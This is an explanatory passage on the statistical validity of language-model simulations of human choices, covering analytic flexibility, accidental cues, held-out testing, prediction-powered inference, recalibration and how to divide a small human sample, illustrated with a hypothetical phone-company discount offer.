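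Researchers can overfit by trying many set-ups and keeping the best, even if each one is reasonable. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 defensible set-ups that combined nine models, several temperature or reasoning settings, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions. Cummins used each one to simulate the same 85 people answering two psychological scales. Set-ups that were good at ranking the people were often poor at reproducing the spread of answers or the correlation between the scales.

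Cummins then repeated part of the early study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 alternative set-ups. That study compared how survey answers relate to one another in human and simulated data. Across the set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could legitimately have reported either that the simulation worked well or that it hardly worked.

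Suppose the phone company tries 20 prompts that have nothing to do with its customers, and each gives a random acceptance rate between 40% and 90%. If the true rate is 70%, the closest prompt will miss it by only about one percentage point on average. That prompt would seem accurate only by chance, and it would be no better than the other 19 at predicting the response to the next offer.

### When the predictor learns an accidental cue

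Like a prompt, a choice predictor can fit its data for the wrong reason, by relying on something that happened to accompany the choices. Suppose the phone company has only ever offered discounts above 20% in December, when customers are keen to settle their bills. A predictor may learn that December raises acceptance and ignore the discount. If the data are split at random, large discounts occur only in December in both the training and test sets. The test therefore doesn't reveal the mistake, and the predictor fails when the company offers 25% off in June.

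Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found failures of this type in predictors that use a language model to turn a description into a list of numbers and then fit a regression to those numbers. In one test, the predictor received only the trial number ("This is trial 1" and so on) and had to predict a person's brain activity during a series of choices. Its predictions typically correlated at about 0.6 with the activity in randomly held-out trials. Brain activity drifts slowly, so trial 57 resembles trials 56 and 58, which were often in the training data. The predictor had learned nothing about the choices, and its correlation dropped to zero when Schlegelmilch and Dome instead held out the trials with the most extreme activity.

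In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. The predictor predicted about 72% of choices correctly in a random split, but it badly exaggerated how much more people explore in long games than in short ones.

Another of their examples is a less convincing criticism. A model was trained to predict how severe people think 777 diseases are. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings in a random split, but its average predictions went in the wrong direction when the most or least severe third was missing from training. A model trained without high ratings is unlikely to predict one, so this test is harsher than most users need. A company rarely has to predict acceptance rates outside the range it has observed, but it often has to predict the response to a new discount, which is the reason to keep a whole discount level out of training.

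### Testing on a list fixed in advance

Manning and Horton's random sample of games protects against all three problems, provided that the researcher finishes the simulation before drawing the sample. The researcher then can't tune the prompt to the sampled games. An accidental cue that works in only a few games will improve predictions only for those games. Any games the model has read about will make up about the same share of the sample as of the full list, so they won't distort the estimated average for the list.

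The phone company could do the same by writing down every offer it might make next year. Ten discounts, three contract lengths and four kinds of gift make 120 offers. It would finalize its simulation, then draw 40 of the offers at random and make each one to a few customers. The average error on those 40 is an unbiased estimate of the average error on all 120.

For such a test, as for fine-tuning, many offers with a few people each are better than the reverse. If a simulation's advantage over a rival varies between settings with variance V, and a single person's choice adds noise with variance S, the average over n settings with m people each has variance

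(V + S/m) / n.

Suppose V is 0.25 and S is 1. Spreading 4,500 people over 1,500 games gives a standard error of √((0.25 + 0.33)/1,500) ≈ 0.02. Spreading the same number of people over 15 games gives √((0.25 + 0.003)/15) ≈ 0.13, more than six times as large. Adding people to a game makes the result for that game more precise but provides no information about other games.

The estimate is an average over the 883,320 games on the list, and it doesn't cover other games, such as auctions, or decisions that aren't games. Manning and Horton's mixture did worse than GPT-4o without instructions in more than a quarter of the sampled games, although with three people per game, some of those results must be due to chance.

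### From one family of games to another

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested whether simulated behaviour carries over from one family of games to another. They used Manning and Horton's games and two other collections. In one, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot (public-goods games). In the other, three people bargain over assets without knowing what the assets are worth to one another.

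Na and colleagues had a language model read the records of real players and score each player from 0 to 10 on tendencies taken from earlier research, but only where the record contained direct evidence. A second model then played the games with these scores in its prompt. The researchers looked for the scores that brought simulated results closest to human ones, and tested them on new people playing under rules not used in the first stage.

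In all three families, prompts with a single well-chosen score worked better than prompts with no description or a general-purpose persona. Complete profiles had no clear advantage over the single score. Some scores made the simulation worse than it was with no description. Most scores that helped under the old rules also helped under the new ones. These results support Manning and Horton's view that a relevant theory matters more than a detailed description of a person.

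Profiles from one family were much less reliable in another, and each family's own records gave the best results. Borrowed profiles sometimes improved predictions and sometimes made them worse than using no profile. Transfer could also work from one family to another but fail in reverse. Brand and colleagues found a similar pattern in market research, where fine-tuning on laptop data didn't help with tablets. A phone company could probably use past renewals to simulate how customers would respond to a new discount, but those records would be a doubtful basis for simulating how customers would bid in an auction for phone numbers.

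### Whether newer models learn as people do

The 11–20 game has only one choice, but many choice predictors must predict people who learn. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models learned over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 15 simple programs with exploitable patterns, such as usually playing the move that would have beaten their own last one. The human data came from 411 people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 received instructions based on those the people had read.

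These three models won more often than people did against the programs with fixed habits, mainly because they found the habits sooner. People who kept playing eventually won at a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the game went on, possibly because it couldn't use a long record.

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues had an AI system write short programs that predicted each player's next move, then examined the simplest ones that worked well. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models counted what the opponent played after each possible previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. Programs built for people predicted the models' moves relatively poorly, and programs built for the models predicted people's moves relatively poorly. The researchers don't claim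 that these programs show what happens inside a person or a model.

If the phone company gives a bigger discount to anyone who threatens to leave, simulated customers based on such models might discover this after one or two renewals, while real customers take years or never notice. A predictor trained on the simulated customers would then greatly overestimate how often real customers threaten to leave.

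In cooperation games, the error can go the other way. Teo had models from the older Qwen 2.5 family play ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four. Each player gets 20 tokens per round, and every token put into the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping their own tokens. In the human data, contributions started near half of the 20 tokens and fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Averaged over the other settings, the simulated contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. The largest model generally kept contributing even when told in the prompt that it was the last round.

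Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and don't revise it during play. A milder reading is possible, because the largest model adjusted its own contribution about as strongly as people do when Teo told it what others contributed on average. Human contributions fall partly because some players contribute little and the rest respond by contributing less. A group of copies of one model may have few low contributors, so there is less to respond to. Grouping the model with recorded choices of real people would help separate the two explanations. Teo also notes that larger models in a benchmark of 25 stopped cooperating in the final round, so the result may not apply to current models.

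Cooperation can appear to decline because of a logging error rather than learning. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examines repeated prisoner's dilemmas between seven models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Recorded cooperation fell over the rounds, as it often does among people, but the program that ran the games had logged every invalid answer as a betrayal. Among valid answers, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. A researcher who compared only the recorded averages with human data could have mistaken the logging error for humanlike behaviour, and a model trained on those records to predict human choices would have learned from invalid answers as if they were betrayals.

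## Correcting simulated data with a human sample

So far, researchers have mostly used human data to judge whether a simulation matches people well enough. They can also use the same data to correct the simulation. If the phone company measures how much more often its simulated customers accept an offer than real customers do, it can subtract the difference from the simulated acceptance rate.

### Assuming a match or measuring the gap

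Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of relying on simulated answers. In the heuristic approach, a researcher finds that simulated and human answers agree in some cases, then treats the two as interchangeable in related cases. In the statistical approach, the researcher collects human answers to a sample of the questions under study and adjusts the simulated result by the measured difference between human and simulated answers. They call this "statistical calibration", which is different from calibrating a predictor's probabilities.

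The heuristic approach needs no new human data, so it is the only one available for people whom researchers can't reach. Its weakness is that errors can be small on average and still distort a finding. If simulated acceptance is 5 percentage points too high for customers who use the company's app and 5 points too low for an equal number who don't, the average is right, but the difference between the two groups is wrong by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite an example from Egami and colleagues in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

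Hullman and colleagues are less strict about exploratory research. Pilot studies with people are usually small, so many of their promising results are due to chance. Researchers can use simulations to test many versions of a study cheaply, find confusing instructions, or help decide which published findings most need repeating. But most effects in social science are small, and a slight bias in the simulation can hide a small effect or produce a false one. In one project they describe, simulations predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 causal relationships, and both mistakes involved smaller effects.

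In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman suggests a use that doesn't require the model to be right about people. A researcher can have it generate data under different assumptions, including awkward ones, and check whether the planned analysis still works.

Lin reaches a similar conclusion from psychology in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. The examples here apply those fallacies to the phone company.

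| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Equating the prediction of words with human intelligence | Assuming that a model that writes like a customer also thinks like one |
| Treating the model as the average human | Taking its answer without a persona as the typical customer's |
| Mistaking a match for an explanation | Concluding from accurate forecasts that customers reason as the model does |
| Attributing human qualities to the model | Believing that a simulated customer is annoyed by a price rise |
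| Essentialising identities | Expecting "aged 70" in a persona to determine the choice |
| Substituting model data for human evidence | Launching the offer without trying it on anyone |

Some of these mistakes harm prediction more than others. A company that only wants good forecasts can ignore whether the model thinks like a customer, but treating the model as the average person or letting age determine choices will make the forecasts worse. Lin supports using simulations for role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computational modelling, as long as researchers validate the results against human data.

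### The basic correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. They demonstrated it on problems in fields such as protein science and astronomy, but it applies equally to simulated choices. Let Y be a person's real choice (1 for accepting, 0 for refusing) and f the simulated one. The average real choice always equals

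average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f).

The company can estimate the average of f precisely, because simulated choices cost almost nothing. It needs real people only to estimate the average gap, Y − f. With N simulated cases and n cases where it has both kinds of choice, the corrected estimate is

(average of f over the N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n shared cases).

Say the company simulates 10,000 of its customers, and 70% accept the offer. It then picks another 200 customers at random, simulates them too, and makes them the real offer. Of these 200, 72% accept in the simulation and 58% accept in reality. The simulation overstated acceptance in this group by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%.

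The correction lowers the 58% observed in real customers to 56% because simulated acceptance was 2 points higher in the shared group than in the larger one. This difference suggests that the 200 customers happened to be slightly keener than usual.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians and regression coefficients, such as the effect of each extra dollar of discount on acceptance. In each case, the researcher measures how the simulation's errors distort the estimate and removes that distortion. The method doesn't assume that the simulation is accurate, so a bad simulation makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

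### How much the simulation adds

The variance of the corrected estimate is

(variance of f − Y)/n + (variance of f)/N,

compared with (variance of Y)/n for the human sample alone. Simulating more customers shrinks only the part divided by N, which is already tiny. The rest depends on the number of real people and on how closely each person's simulated choice matches the real one.

For yes-or-no choices, the variance of f − Y is the share of cases where f and Y disagree, minus the square of the average gap. If simulated and real choices disagree for 20% of the shared customers, the variance is 0.20 − 0.14² = 0.18, while the variance of the real choices is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.24. The table shows how useful the simulation is at this and other rates of agreement. The human sample alone has a margin of error of 6.8 points at 95% confidence.

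| Simulated choices that match the real ones | Margin of error | Number of people who would give the same precision | The same, with a tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (the most possible with a 14-point gap) | 4.9 points | 391 | 422 |
| 80% | 6.0 points | 264 | 308 |
| 74% | 6.9 points | 199 | 253 |
| 54% (no relation to the person's choice) | 9.3 points | 108 | 200 |

At 74% agreement, the basic correction is no better than ignoring the simulation, and below that it is worse. At 80% agreement, simulating a million customers would reduce the margin only from 6.0 to 5.9 points.

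The tuned correction in the last column comes from *PPI++* (2023), which adds a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the simulation:

human average − λ × (simulated average in the shared group − simulated average overall).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. When simulated cases are plentiful, the variance is approximately

[variance of Y − 2λ × covariance of Y and f + λ² × variance of f]/n.

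The variance of the corrected estimate is lowest when λ is the covariance between real and simulated choices divided by the variance of f, the simulated choices. It is then (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the human sample alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated choices. In large samples, the tuned correction is therefore never worse than using the human data alone, but a weak simulation adds almost nothing. A correlation of 0.2, about what digital twins achieved in new studies, improves precision as much as adding 4% more people to the human sample. Matching the precision of a human sample twice as large requires a correlation of 0.71.

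Actual gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones and got the same precision as at most 11,275 human decisions would give. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues added simulated answers to 100 human ones in two surveys and gained up to 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but people's inconsistency limits how much. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has enough human data to measure the gap reliably still needs the simulation. Many researchers would probably prefer to recruit a few more people than to use simulation for a gain of 13%.

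### What the correction assumes

The company has to choose the shared customers at random. If it tries the offer only on people who phone to complain, the gap might be −30 points instead of −14, and the corrected estimate would be far too low. The company can sample some customers more often than others if it knows each customer's probability of being chosen. For example, it could sample older customers twice as often as younger ones and then give each older customer half the weight.

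The simulated and shared customers also have to come from the same population. A gap that the company measured last year, in another country or for another offer may not apply. The correction therefore needs a sample of the people being studied, which is a serious restriction for anyone hoping to avoid surveying them.

Finally, the company must not fit the simulation to the shared customers. If it fine-tunes the model on these 200 people until the model reproduces their 58% acceptance rate, the measured gap will be zero, and the correction will leave the estimate for the other 10,000 customers unchanged, however wrong it is. Trying 20 prompts and keeping the one that best matches the 200 causes a milder version of the same problem.

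One solution is to fine-tune a model on some people's data and measure its errors on the rest, but this leaves less data for each step. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) use all the human data for both steps. They train several copies of a model, each without one part of the data, and measure each copy's errors on the part it didn't learn from. This gave more precise and more stable results than setting aside a fixed share of the data for training.

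### Correcting choices between products

Brand and colleagues estimated willingness to pay with conjoint surveys, in which people choose between products with different features and prices. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) develops a correction for these surveys that works on the choices themselves.

The researchers start with a small set of questions that both people and a language model have answered. They train a small neural network on these answers to estimate the probability of each human choice from the products' features and the language model's choice. They then have the language model answer many more questions and replace each of its choices with the network's probabilities. For example, if the language model picks product A, but the network estimates that people pick A 60% of the time in such cases, the answer counts as 0.6 of a choice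 for A and 0.4 for the alternatives. The researchers then fit a standard choice model to the converted answers.

They tested this on a 2020 survey in which 1,971 Americans each made five choices between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The true values came from the full survey, and each test combined a small sample of human choices with 1,000 simulated ones. Pooling the two without the correction usually gave worse estimates than the human choices alone. The correction reduced the error with every model and prompt, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave the largest savings. The last column of the table is calculated from the published savings.

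| Human choices used | Saving in human data | Human choices needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.8% | about 248 |
| 100 | 58.0% | about 238 |
| 150 | 50.2% | about 301 |
| 200 | 24.9% | about 266 |

Each respondent made five choices, so the largest percentage saving amounts to only about 40 respondents. The benefit also shrinks quickly as human data accumulate. With 200 human choices, models without fine-tuning saved 15% at most, and two set-ups with older models saved nothing. In a second survey, about sports cars, savings ranged from 5.1% to 60.3%. At 200 human choices, only three of ten set-ups had a saving statistically distinguishable from zero. The published version of *Large Language Models for Market Research* discloses research funding from OpenAI.

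Some of the gain may not come from the simulation. With 50 human choices, the saving was between 72% and 80% for every model and prompt, which is surprising if the quality of the simulated choices matters much. Estimates from so few choices are very noisy, and a small network might smooth out much of the noise on its own. Running the same two steps without simulated choices would have tested this, but the main results don't include that comparison.

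Wang and colleagues also found that simulated answers can become worse substitutes for human answers and still be as useful after correction. They pooled answers from an early version of GPT-3.5 with 50 human choices. Without correction, pooling reduced the error by 11 percentage points, but it increased the error by 17 points when the model compared the vaccines feature by feature before choosing. After correction, the answers reduced the error by 14 points without this reasoning and by 15 points with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning made the choices too rational, but the correction can easily learn and remove a consistent error of that kind.

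Their method did better than prediction-powered inference in this survey. With 50 human choices, neither the basic nor the tuned version of prediction-powered inference produced usable estimates. With larger samples, the tuned version was still slightly worse than human data alone, which can happen because its guarantee holds only for large samples. In artificial data with two features, the tuned version and their method performed about equally well, but with ten, their method was clearly better. However, their method relies on the network having learned the relation between simulated and human choices correctly, which prediction-powered inference doesn't require.

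### From 10% of the regions to the whole country

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Amazon, applied the same idea to online shopping in *Agentic Economic Modeling*. They first used a conjoint survey about delivery options. For one test product, they learned the correction from 10% of the customers and applied it to simulated choices for the rest. The corrected choices gave more accurate estimates of what customers valued than the 10% sample alone. Uncorrected choices alone gave slightly less accurate estimates than that sample.

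Their harder test was a regional experiment in which the company added features to its fast delivery options in some areas of the United States but not others. Across the country, the change lowered the share of orders with same-day delivery by 0.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether they could have run the experiment in only 10% of the areas and simulated the rest.

One study had a language model choose delivery options as more than 17,000 personas. The human data contained only each area's shares of the delivery options, not individual choices. The correction therefore learned a weight for each combination of persona and order so that the weighted simulated choices matched the human shares in 10% of the areas.

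| Estimate | Change in same-day share, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Full human experiment | −60 ± 8 |
| Human data from 10% of areas | −57 ± 27 |
| Weighted personas in the other 90% | −65 ± 10 |
| Alternative correction in the other 90% | −39 ± 9 |

The weighted personas gave an estimate close to the real result, with a much narrower margin of error than the small human experiment. The alternative correction, which converted the choices one at a time before averaging them, had an equally narrow margin but missed the real result. The researchers could not have known which correction to trust without the full experiment. The small human experiment's estimate had a wide margin, but it was unbiased.

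Zhang and colleagues calculated the margins of error by repeating the whole procedure 20 times with different random draws of personas and areas. This is much better than basing them only on the number of simulated choices, which would make them almost zero. They acknowledge that their margins don't account for the possibility that the correction has the wrong form, and suggest adding a step that measures the remaining error on human data, as prediction-powered inference does.

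Two shortcuts failed. Putting the usual delivery shares into the prompt produced an effect of +4 basis points, in the wrong direction. Using human data from all areas but only the first day moved the estimate from −17 only to −24 basis points, because the effect grew over time and the simulation could not predict this growth.

### Predictions inside randomised experiments

If the phone company is running a randomised experiment anyway, it can use a language model with much less risk. Randomly assigning customers to a large or small discount makes the two groups alike on average, but one may still contain more loyal customers by chance. The model's predictions, made before the experiment, can reveal this imbalance.

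Suppose 62% of one group accept the large discount and 40% of the other accept the small one, a difference of 22 points. Before the experiment, the company had a language model predict each customer's chance of accepting the same standard offer. The predictions average 55% in the first group and 52% in the second, so the first group was probably already more willing to accept. If a 1-point difference in predictions typically goes with a half-point difference in real acceptance, the company should subtract 1.5 points for the 3-point gap, leaving an estimated effect of 20.5 points.

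*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) recommends making this adjustment with a regression, which has a "do no harm" property, meaning that it gains precision from good predictions without being biased by poor ones. The predictions must use only information from before the experiment. But in an application on a technology platform, language-model predictions added little once the regression included each user's earlier behaviour. A phone company with good records of past renewals should expect a similarly small gain.

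Other recent methods differ mainly in how they use the predictions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) adds them to an existing estimator that makes no assumption about their quality. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) corrects the predictions first and lets the correction vary between people. In simulations based on a real trial, this made it easier to detect that a treatment worked better for some people than for others.

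van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, cover experiments in which researchers have predictions for everyone but human outcomes for only some. Their estimators of the average effect are unbiased even in small samples, an improvement on methods whose guarantees hold only in large ones. They also provide software that helps researchers to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

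### Requiring an equivalence test

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) proposes that simulated results must pass an equivalence test before they are used. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small study can miss even a large difference between simulated and human results. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, then has to show that the true difference is no larger than this in either direction.

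Before this test, Yang's protocol requires at least 500 cases with both a simulated and a human response, including at least 50 for each condition. The researcher gives up on the simulation if its average bias is as large as the effect of interest, or if its responses vary more than ten times as much as people's. The protocol has no rule for responses that vary too little, although that is the more common problem, and it even requires fewer simulated responses when they are more uniform.

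The equivalence test can require more people than the simulation saves. For answers on a scale from 0 to 1, Yang suggests a limit of 0.01, or 1 percentage point for a yes-or-no choice. If about half of the customers accept each of two offers and the simulated effect is exactly right, the company would need roughly 43,000 people per offer for an 80% chance of passing the test. With that many people, it could measure the effect directly to within 0.7 points. A limit of 5 points would still require about 1,700 people per offer.

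Yang also argues that a well-calibrated language model can, in theory, estimate average responses as well as human data can. The proof assumes that the model learned from a representative sample of the population being studied, which is doubtful for the chat models that researchers mostly use. In any case, passing the equivalence test would be good evidence only about the experiment that the researcher tested. For that experiment, it makes more sense to use the human data to correct the simulated estimate than to decide whether to accept it.

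### Recalibrating a choice predictor

Prediction-powered inference gives the phone company an accurate estimate of the acceptance rate or of a discount's effect. It doesn't predict which customers will accept. Subtracting 14 percentage points from every customer's predicted probability would correct the average, but a prediction of 95% might need to fall by 25 points, and a prediction of 10% might need to rise.

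Recalibration adjusts a choice predictor's probabilities at each level. In the hotel game, researchers improved calibration by adding human players to the training data. With recalibration, the company leaves the predictor alone and learns a rule for converting its output. It needs real customers who played no part in training. A common rule uses the odds of acceptance, which are the probability of accepting divided by the probability of refusing:

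log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds).

A value of b below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, while a moves all probabilities up or down. Setting a to −0.12 and b to 0.33 turns the earlier discount predictor's forecasts of 95% and 10% into the true rates, 70% and 30%. The same rule would turn a forecast of 80% for another offer into 58%.

Fitting the rule means estimating only two numbers, so it doesn't take many people. With 100 real customers for each discount, the observed acceptance rates would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true ones. A more flexible rule, such as a separate correction for every band of ten points, could correct a more complicated pattern of errors but would need far more data.

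Recalibration can't separate customers who received the same predicted probability. If b is positive, customers stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Accuracy can change only where a probability crosses 50%. For example, the predictor that relied on a stereotype about age could become perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish older customers who use the app from those who don't.

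To fix this, the company has to include app use in the correction. It could use data from real customers to train a small model that takes both the original forecast and app use as inputs, much as Wang and colleagues' network takes the simulated choice and the product's features. Each extra input requires more human data, and eventually the company might do just as well to train a model on customer data alone.

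### Dividing a small human sample

A company that only wants an average can use its whole human sample for the correction, provided that it hasn't used any of those people to choose a prompt or train a model. A company that wants forecasts for individual customers needs people for up to three jobs. With 300 customers, it might divide them like this:

| Job | Customers | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
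| Training | 150 | Choosing prompts, fine-tuning the data generator or adding human choices to the training data |
| Recalibration | 50 | Fitting the two numbers in the conversion rule |
| Testing | 100 | Measuring accuracy and calibration |

These group sizes are a judgement. The training group is the largest because training needs the most data, and in the hotel game, data from 110 people was enough to greatly improve a generator. Each customer's choices must all stay in the same group. With only 50 or 60 customers in total, it would probably be better to skip training and use their choices to recalibrate and test an existing predictor.

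If the predictor is right 70% of the time in a test on 100 customers, the margin of error is 9 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify a predictor that is no better than guessing, but not to choose between two good ones.

The company could make better use of the same 300 customers by rotating their roles, as Zrnic and Candès's method does. It could divide them into five groups of 60, train on three groups, recalibrate on the fourth and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each group has been the test group once. Every customer then contributes to the test score, and the margin falls to about 5 points. The score applies to the procedure as a whole, so the company can use all 300 customers to build its final predictor.

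Rotation protects the score only if the company settles its procedure in advance. If it looks at the result, rewrites the personas and runs everything again, it has started to fit its choices to the test customers. It then needs new test customers, which it can get by recording forecasts for next month's renewals before those customers decide.
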